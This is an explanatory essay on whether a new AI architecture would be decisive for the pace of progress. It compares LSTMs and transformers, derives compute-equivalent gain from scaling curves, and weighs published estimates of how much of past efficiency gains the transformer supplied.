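# Would a new architecture for intelligence decide the pace of AI progress?

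## What counts as a new architecture, and what "decisive" could mean

The architecture of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is its overall design, meaning the operations it applies to its input and how information flows between them. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. AI has advanced quickly since then through bigger computers, more data and many improvements to the parts and training of transformers. Researchers disagree about whether this can continue or whether the pace of further progress depends on finding a different design. Part of the disagreement is over words, because people define "architecture" differently and mean different things when they call a discovery decisive.

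### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people have written. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is its prediction error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, adjusts it slightly in that direction, and repeats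 this over an enormous number of tokens. Some loss always remains, because no text is wholly predictable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, estimates that training its larger translation model took 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs.

### The LSTM and the transformer

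Before 2017, the usual design for text models was the recurrent neural network, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, updating a list of numbers, called its state, using only the old state and the current token. To retain information from the beginning of a text, it has to preserve that information through every later update.

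Plain recurrent networks learn to do this badly. Training sends an error signal backwards through the same chain of steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, a signal that travels back 100 steps shrinks to about one 38,000th of its size; if it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, fixed the factor at exactly 1. They built a memory cell that passes its own value on to itself unchanged, and surrounded it with gates, small learned units that multiply whatever flows through them by a number between 0 and 1. Their network could link events more than 1,000 steps apart. A few years later Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a gate for erasing, which gave the version that became standard:

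$$C_t = f_t \cdot C_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{C}_t$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is the old content of the cell and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content survives, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content enters. In an example from *Understanding LSTM Networks* (Olah, 2015), the cell might hold the gender of a sentence's subject, which helps predict the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the forget gate falls towards 0 for the numbers that store the old gender, and the input gate lets the new gender in. An output gate controls how much of the cell affects the prediction at each step.

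A transformer has no such chain. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. At every position it compares the query with the keys of all positions, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values according to those shares:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of the whole text. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and dividing by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. In the sentence "The nurse closed the window because she was cold," the query at "she" may match the key at "nurse" best, in which case most of the information at "she" comes from "nurse" in one operation, however many words separate them. A model that predicts text blocks out later positions, so each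 token draws only on itself and what came before. A small ordinary network, the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately, and the model repeats these two steps in each layer of a stack.

Vaswani and colleagues compared recurrence and attention theoretically. For a text of *n* tokens, a recurrent layer needs on the order of *n* sequential steps, and a signal between distant tokens may have to pass through all of them. With attention, both numbers stay constant, so the hardware can process every position at once during training, though a transformer still generates its output one token at a time. However, the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of *n*, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work.

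The 2017 architecture was new because it dropped recurrence. Attention already existed, and in 2015 Olah had reported a common opinion among researchers that it was the next big step, though he meant it as an addition to recurrent networks.

### Four levels of change

A *component* is a part that engineers can replace without changing the overall design, such as an activation function (the simple curve each unit applies to its input) or the method of marking word order. The *training recipe* consists of the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the schedule for how large the adjustments are, and the split of compute between a bigger model and more data. Changes to the data belong at the same level because they also leave the network's design alone. The *architecture* is that overall design, such as the LSTM or the transformer. A *learning paradigm* is broader still and describes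 how a system acquires its abilities, for example by predicting human text, by trial and error, or by continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after the initial training).

*Content* is what a system knows or has learned, as opposed to the design that learns and uses it. The economist Robin Hanson relies on this contrast in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, though he uses "architecture" to mean the design of thinking in general, which includes paradigms.

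The distinction between a system's parts and how they fit together is older than modern AI. Henderson and Clark (1990) used it in *Architectural Innovation* to explain why established firms sometimes struggle with apparently minor changes to a product. Their example is a ceiling fan. Better blades are an incremental innovation, because the parts improve but their core concepts and the links between them stay the same. A portable fan is an architectural innovation, because much the same blade, motor and controls fit together differently. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, because both the concepts and the links change. A modular innovation changes a core concept but not the links, as when digital dialing replaced analog dialing in telephones.

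They also described how, once an industry settles on a dominant design, engineers stop reconsidering the basic choices and refine the parts. This describes AI since 2017 rather well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, compares the language model GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look very different.

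In other respects the scheme fits AI badly. Henderson and Clark define a component as a "physically distinct" portion of the product with a well-defined function. The parts of a neural network are sets of arithmetic operations, and training adjusts all their weights together, so replacing one part changes what the others learn. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that several improvements combined yielded a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains, as one would expect if the parts are not really separate. The scheme also describes products that don't learn, such as fans, and has no category for a change in data or training, which in AI can transform what a network does even when its design stays the same.

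Even the transformer is hard to classify in Henderson and Clark's scheme. Attention, feed-forward layers and most of its other parts already existed, which suggests an architectural innovation in their narrow sense of old parts linked in new ways. But the transformer discarded recurrence, which had been the core concept for carrying information along a sentence, and that sounds like a radical innovation. Their scheme can probably accommodate such mixed cases, since they call their distinctions matters of degree.

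### Five examples

*Rotary position encoding* is easy to classify as a component rather than a new architecture. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs some marker of position. The original design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's numbers. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys, as *Translution* (2025) describes, so that position affects attention scores only through relative distance. In two dimensions, it rotates the query at position *m* by an angle *mθ* and the key at position *n* by *nθ*. The effect of position on their match then depends only on *(m − n)θ*, which is the same for words 3 and 5 as for words 1,003 and 1,005. The rest of the network can stay the same. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls rotary encoding a core component of modern transformers.

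*Mixture of experts* is harder to classify. It replaces a transformer's feed-forward layers with many parallel copies, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can hold far more weights without using them all on every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token; the router picks 8 of 256 experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) calls this "an architecture", and routing does change how information flows. But DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) places the model "still within the Transformer" framework. Mixture of experts was also used with recurrent networks before transformers, which favors calling it a component that either design can use. Vaswani and colleagues list a mixture-of-experts model among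 the earlier translation systems they beat, and cite the work behind it as an improvement to recurrent networks.

The *change from LSTM to transformer* is a change of architecture by any definition, and a large one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute.

*Reinforcement learning for reasoning* does not change the network's architecture. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often one whose answer a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), and *Assembly of Experts* treats an updated R1 as another model with the V3 architecture. The method is therefore either a change to the training recipe or a new paradigm. A 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann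 LeCun and Jitendra Malik, summarized in The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, separates learning from observation, which includes text prediction, from learning from action, which includes trial and error. By that test, reinforcement learning for reasoning is a new paradigm. But the model has already learned a great deal from human text before this training begins, so one could also call it an extra stage in the recipe. "Paradigm" seems the better label because the source of the learning signal changes, not merely a setting, though this paradigm is added on top of another.

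A *system that keeps learning after deployment* is the hardest case to classify, because engineers can pursue it at several levels. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, and new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One workaround is to let the system store notes and reread them, which adds content but leaves the weights and design unchanged. Another is to keep updating the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) does this with a standard transformer that can attend only to a window of recent tokens. The model keeps training on a long text as it processes it, which compresses the text into its weights. The paper treats handling long texts as a problem of continual learning "rather than architecture design", but its method ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention on a text of 128,000 tokens,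 and speed on long texts is what people usually want from a new architecture.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that there is a firm line. They describe a model and its training as one set of nested optimization problems. In the design they built on this idea, fast-changing parts handle the immediate context and slower ones hold stable patterns (IBM, *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*).

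Writers also disagree about what continual learning includes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts both stored states and changed weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines it by changed weights, but gives the optimists' reply that a model able to keep six months of work in its context might not need to change its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several methods on tasks that arrive in sequence. Methods that only revise the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use coped best with changed facts, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single ability, and that whether the weights have to change depends on how the world changes. *Where Should LLM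 Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) recommends studying adaptation with and without weight changes together. It seems reasonable to speak of a new paradigm when learning makes lasting changes to the weights, and of a new architecture only when the network's own operations change as well.

How "architecture" is defined affects the answer to the main question. Suppose that in a few years a laboratory lets an ordinary transformer keep updating its weights while in use, and AI progress then speeds up a great deal. Someone who reserves "architecture" for the network's design would say the transformer was enough, while someone who uses the word as Hanson does would say a new architecture was decisive, even if they agreed about everything that happened. Epoch AI counts the transformer, reasoning models, rotary encoding and data filtering all as "software progress". That category is sensible for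 measuring the overall pace, but it is too broad to show whether architecture drove it.

### Four senses of "decisive"

A new architecture could be decisive in four senses. It could be *necessary*, meaning that nobody reaches the goal without it. It could have the *largest share*, accounting for most of the progress. It could cause a *jump*, an abrupt rise in the pace. Or it could give its finder a *lead*, putting them far ahead of everyone else. People arguing about AI can easily shift from one sense to another, and an invented example helps to keep the senses separate.

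Suppose a laboratory discovers a design, D, and over the following decade the compute needed to match a skilled professional falls by a factor of 10,000. If no transformer of any size could have matched the professional, D was necessary. It could still have had a small share of the gain, if it supplied a factor of 10 and better parts and data supplied the other 1,000. Now suppose instead that D supplied the factor of 1,000, but a transformer with 1,000 times the compute would have done as well. D then has the largest share but is not strictly necessary, although in practice it is necessary if nobody can afford that much compute.

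D could account for a large share of progress without causing a jump. It might save only half the compute when it is discovered and reach its factor of 1,000 after ten years of building bigger machines, with no single year standing out. Even if D does cause a jump, the laboratory may not gain a lead, because if it publishes D and its rivals adopt it within months, everyone speeds up together.

A lead can also grow without a jump. If the laboratory keeps D secret, and D improves the laboratory's efficiency by 30 percent a year relative to its rivals, then after eight years the rivals need about eight times as much compute for the same result. Henderson and Clark describe a rough parallel from business history. In the mid-1970s, competitors began to sell copiers that were smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. The new machines needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies.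 Even so, Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in the meantime.

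## How the gain from a change is measured, and why it can grow with scale

The usual measure of how much a change improves an AI system is its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of 77 for the change from LSTM to transformer. The measure puts a new activation function and a new architecture on the same scale. But the same change can have a gain of 2 in a small experiment and 40 in a large training run, so a single number may be a poor summary of its effect.

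### The definition

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" to measure techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. Five percentage points may mean more on one test than on another, so they converted every improvement into training compute. They start with a plain model trained with compute *C*, apply the technique, record the new score, and estimate the compute *C′* that the plain model would have needed to reach it. The gain is *C′/C*, so if the plain model would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

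Gundlach and colleagues turned this number into a function of compute. If the old design reaches some performance with compute *C*, the new design reaches the same performance with *C/f(C)*, where *f(C)* is the gain. A gain of 1 means the change makes no difference, and a gain below 1 means the new design needs more compute than the old one.

For language models, "performance" usually means reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the loss that no model could avoid. Gundlach and colleagues put the unavoidable loss at 1.9 for the web text they used, while other estimates for similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Using 1.9, a model with a total loss of 3.4 has a reducible loss of 1.5.

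### Deriving the gain from two curves

Reducible loss tends to follow a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same fraction. For the old and the new design, write:

$$L_1(C) = A_1 C^{-a_1} \qquad\qquad L_2(C) = A_2 C^{-a_2}$$

The coefficient *A* sets the height of the curve and the scaling exponent *a* sets how steeply it falls. Ten times the compute removes about 15 percent of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.07, and about 19 percent if it is 0.09.

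By definition, the new design with compute *C/f* has the same loss as the old design with compute *C*:

$$A_2 \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-a_2} = A_1 C^{-a_1}$$

Dividing both sides by $A_2$ gives:

$$\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-a_2} = \frac{A_1}{A_2}\, C^{-a_1}$$

Raising both sides to the power $-1/a_2$ gives:

$$\frac{C}{f} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{-1/a_2} C^{\,a_1/a_2}$$

Solving for *f* gives:

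$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/a_2} C^{\,1 - a_1/a_2}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two designs form parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them represents the gain. If the new design has the larger exponent, the power of *C* is positive and the gain grows with compute.

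The gain from a change can also shrink as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a study of data filtering in which discarding poor text helped when compute was small, but keeping all of it worked best with enough compute.

When the scaling exponent is small, a small error in measuring loss can cause a large error in the estimated gain. With an exponent of 0.09, for example, a component that doubles efficiency lowers reducible loss by only about 6 percent.

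### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the old design has an exponent of 0.07 and the new one has an exponent of 0.09. The power of *C* in the formula is then 1 − 0.07/0.09, or about 0.222. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10<sup>0.222</sup>, or about 1.67, and six such increases multiply it by about 21.5.

Suppose a laboratory tests this design against the old one at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs and measures a gain of a factor of 2. It also tests a new component, which does not change the exponent, and measures the same gain. The laboratory could not tell the two changes apart from their gains at that scale, but at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs the component's gain is still a factor of 2, while the design's is a factor of about 43.

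The result also depends on which design's compute one holds fixed, as Davidson and colleagues point out. The formula above starts from the old design's budget and calculates how much less compute the new one needs. One could instead start from the new design's budget and calculate how much more the old one would need. The two answers agree when the gain is constant, but in the example the first grows 1.67-fold with each tenfold increase in compute and the second grows 1.93-fold, though the curves are the same.

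Real gains need not follow a power law. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to Hoffmann's allocation. It gives about 2.6 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs, falls to about 1.1 at 10<sup>18</sup>, and then rises to 3.4 at 10<sup>22</sup> and about 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>. A researcher who tested the change only between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs would have concluded that the gain was disappearing.

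### When the better design starts out worse

A steeper curve can begin above the old one, in which case the new design loses at small scale and wins at large scale. The crossing point is where *f(C)* equals 1. Setting the formula to 1 and solving for compute gives:

$$C_{\times} = \left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/(a_2 - a_1)}$$

If the exponents stay at 0.07 and 0.09 and the new design's coefficient is 2.51 times the old one's, the curves cross at about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, which is 2.51 raised to the power 1/0.02, or 50. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, the new design has about 10 percent more reducible loss and needs 2.8 times the compute to match the old one. At 10<sup>26</sup>, it needs less than a twentieth of the old one's compute to match it.

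| Old design's compute (FLOPs) | Component worth 2× | Steeper design worth 2× at 10<sup>18</sup> | Steeper design that starts out worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | 43 | 7.7 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 | 120 | 21.5 |

The 50th power also makes the crossing point very hard to locate. If the new design's coefficient were 10 percent higher, the curves would cross at about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, which is over a hundred times more compute. This sensitivity makes such a design hard to spot early.

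Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a pattern of this kind in small experiments. They sorted changes into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly with more compute, then trained small language models of two sizes with and without them. The first kind helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5. The second kind hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. This is what one would expect as models approach a crossing point, but two sizes are too few to establish a curve, and the second kind did not clearly beat the baseline at either size. The paper also cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

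Extrapolating from small experiments is risky even when the curves fit well. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from all the changes they studied, at 2023 levels of compute, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference design

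A laboratory could adopt the steeper design from the worked example, make no further discoveries, and train with four times as much compute each year, which is roughly how fast the compute behind notable models has grown. Its efficiency would improve by about 49 percent a year relative to the old design, because the gap between the two designs widens with compute, but it would not improve at all relative to the design the laboratory already uses.

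Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example, using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when these models are compared with an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when the same models are compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its weights on every token.

The figure of exactly zero is doubtful because it rests on an estimate, taken from earlier papers, that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of a factor of 2. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over a dense transformer grows with compute. Their fitted curve predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs for a design that activates about 3 percent of its experts per token. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with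 0.85 billion active weights and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This one comparison supports the size of the gain, but the evidence that the gain grows comes from the fitted curves. If the curves are right, Gundlach and colleagues' series would also show some progress against a dense transformer. That progress would still come from adding compute to a method researchers already had, and the argument about reference designs would still hold.

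A rate such as "algorithms become twice as efficient every year" is therefore incomplete without a stated starting design. Readers also can't tell from such a rate whether researchers made many discoveries or made one and then bought bigger computers.

Historical records don't easily settle this either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Their main statistical model treats progress as a steady yearly multiplier on a model's size and data, with fixed scaling exponents, and implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. But they tried around 90 versions, and the ones with varying exponents predicted held-out results almost as well. Later models generally had more compute as well as newer methods, so a steeper scaling curve and a steady supply of small improvements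 would look similar in the data.

The same ambiguity affects estimates based on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a straight line to relate a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute. Its main estimate assumes that better methods raise the line without changing its slope, though the paper acknowledges that the slope may change. Testing this would require comparing old and new methods at several very different compute budgets, which the paper leaves for future work.

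### What the measure misses

An estimate of compute-equivalent gain is only as reliable as its baseline. Davidson and colleagues first estimated that asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Their baseline came from PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member had too little training data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it should have, and so made the gain look larger. With a better-trained family, though also a different set of tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. The result on an eighth, 0.05, is meaningless because the method assumes that more compute helps, and without step-by-step reasoning the larger model had done worse than the smaller one.

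The choice of test can change the measured gain even more. OpenAI made InstructGPT by using human ratings to train GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 when people rated how well it followed instructions, but on many standard language benchmarks there was no gain.

Some valuable changes hardly affect the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues mention RMSNorm, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, which saves little compute but makes training more stable. The measure understates the value of that stability to a laboratory whose large training run might otherwise collapse halfway. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on existing chips, saves time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. The measure probably also understates the gain from the transformer, whose training makes better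 use of parallel hardware than an LSTM's does.

The measured gain also leaves out running costs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a factor of 10 in training compute, but these models cost substantially more to run because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. For mixture of experts, the measure omits demands on hardware. Sanderson and colleagues note that the hardware has to store every expert, active or not, and move data between them.

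The gain is undefined when the old design can't do the task. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model browse the web or run code. No amount of training compute would let a bare language model do either, so there is no *C′* to divide by. The same would happen if an old design's performance leveled off below the new one's. In such cases the new design is necessary, which no finite gain can show.

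## How much of past progress came from the transformer

Estimates of the transformer's share of past gains in training efficiency range from about a fifth to nearly three quarters. The low figure comes from a statistical analysis of published language models, and the high one comes from small experiments extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models.

### The estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their halving time of about eight months over 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this a naive extrapolation, since nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The halving time is also very uncertain. Their published abstract gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the gain over nine years would be only about 30-fold.

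In a comparison of 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, the transformer lowered reducible loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6 percent. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, achieving this small reduction through compute alone would take about 7 times as much at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A later fit of the same equation gives a factor of 9.6.

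Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to divide the total among its causes by comparing logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 7 is about 20 percent of the logarithm of 20,000, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the efficiency gain, or nearly two years' worth of progress. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period and accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the combined gain from compute and algorithms. On these figures, the transformer supplied less than a tenth of the combined gain. Ho and colleagues add that this estimate could be too low if the transformer is what allowed laboratories to use so much compute productively.

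Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a factor of 60, but Ho and colleagues' statistical analysis gives a much smaller figure. The 60 probably comes from an example Ho and colleagues use to explain compute-equivalent gain. They cite Hernandez and Brown's earlier finding that a transformer from 2017 matched a translation system from 2014 with 61 times less compute. That comparison covers a single translation task and includes three years of other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues describe their own estimate of 77 at 2017 levels of compute as slightly larger than earlier ones, but it is roughly ten times what Ho and colleagues' statistical analysis gives.

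The estimate of 20 to 50 by Sanderson and colleagues is also based on translation results. They took training compute figures from the original transformer paper, where the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs and a strong competitor used 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, about 23 times as much. The larger transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute of another competitor with similar performance. But that competitor was an ensemble, which combines several trained models and so uses several times as much compute, and it was convolutional rather than an LSTM.

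The statistical estimate, by contrast, may well be too low. Its equation assumes that the transformer can lower the loss curve but not make it steeper, so the gain hardly changes with scale (6.6 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, 7.2 at 10<sup>25</sup>). Transformers are newer than most of the recurrent networks in the data, so some of the transformer's contribution can end up in the equation's steady yearly trend. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the length of the texts, and transformers may do relatively better on long ones.

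They also tested whether the pace had changed, by fitting separate rates before and after a chosen year. With the cut-off at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards, but other cut-off years showed only a slight difference. They concluded that the evidence for a drastic speedup was weak, though their data could have missed a smaller one.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapping one part at a time for an alternative. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

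| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

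Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" that brought back an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare this to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

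The size of this shortfall depends on the method, however. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the gain was 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. Sanderson and colleagues found hardly any shortfall. In their smaller model, layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48, while the separate gains multiply to 3.65. The parts probably interact, but it isn't clear how much.

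On the fitted curves, switching from an LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 out of the total 7.9, so even in these tiny models this switch mattered more than the later changes. After including generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), Gundlach and colleagues reach a total of only about 76, far short of 22,000.

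### A gap that widens with compute

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To test this, they trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches 2.5 at several times 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs, while the largest LSTM used about 10<sup>17</sup>. That estimate assumes the usual six operations per weight per token, for 20.5 million weights and 40 tokens of training text per weight.

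The fitted scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Most of the increase therefore came with the original transformer architecture. Later additions to it and changes of optimizer had little effect on the exponent.

Sanderson and colleagues, who had drawn the same distinction a little earlier, found that the largest advances tend to need a lot of compute before they help much. They put the gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 and from mixture of experts at 7 to 11, but the gains from rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they expect to help at any scale, at only about 1.7 each. The classification relies partly on judgment, and their experiments don't fit it perfectly. The combined gain from the changes that should help at any scale fell from 3.5 in a model of about 50 million weights to 1.8 in one of about 110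 million. If that decline continued, later parts would matter even less at large scale than Gundlach and colleagues assume. But both models trained for the same fixed number of steps, so the gain may have fallen because the larger model was further from fully trained.

### Rebuilding the extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves for reducible loss are:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Retro}} = 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

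Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. With that much compute, the Retro Transformer's curve gives a reducible loss of about 0.81. The LSTM's curve reaches that loss at about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, 1,400 times as much. They report a factor of 1,309, and the rounding of the published exponents probably explains the difference.

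This comparison assumes that developers split compute well between model size and data, which they may not have done before 2022. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, Kaplan and colleagues' formulas give a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens of text, while Hoffmann and colleagues' give about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. Researchers call the second approach Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. According to their loss formula, moving from the first split to the second improves compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at this budget. Ho and colleagues separately calculated a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

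Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 352 (1,309 divided by 3.7) to the change from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, roughly the 1.33 for later parts times 2 for mixture of experts.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
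| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Later parts and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. The transformer's share of 72 percent depends on the order in which one counts the changes, because it comes from comparing an LSTM that already has a good split of compute with a transformer that has Kaplan's poor one. If both designs get a good split, the architecture is worth the full factor of 1,309 and its share is 88 percent. Gundlach and colleagues left out a factor of up to 3 for better data and 1.68 for better tokenizers because they considered those estimates too uncertain. With both included at full value, the transformer's share would fall from 72 to about 60 percent.

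With compute growing about fourfold a year, a 1,309-fold increase takes roughly five years. Without the transformer, LSTMs would by this estimate have reached the same loss about five years later. The actual delay would probably have been longer, because an LSTM has to process text one token at a time even during training.

### How far to trust it

Epoch AI objects that the study infers gains at compute scales about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. The extrapolation is even longer for the compute at which an LSTM would match a 2023 transformer. That estimate extends the LSTM's line about eight orders of magnitude, from about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs to nearly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Nobody has trained an LSTM language model with that much compute to check.

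Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to split compute, partly because they fitted curves to models that were too small. They also left out some of the weights and used an unsuitable warm-up period for the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are small too, so they could have a similar problem.

The transformer's curve is better supported than the LSTM's. An independent study with the same tokenizer and similar data found transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, which fits the 0.093 here, although Hoffmann and colleagues' data and tokenizer gave 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on LSTM scaling. They took some care over their LSTM baseline, removing dropout (which switches off random units during training) because it made the model worse, and checking that one layer worked better than two. But they sent the error signal back through only 32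 tokens, which may have prevented the LSTM from learning the long-range links it was designed for. They also excluded later versions of the LSTM.

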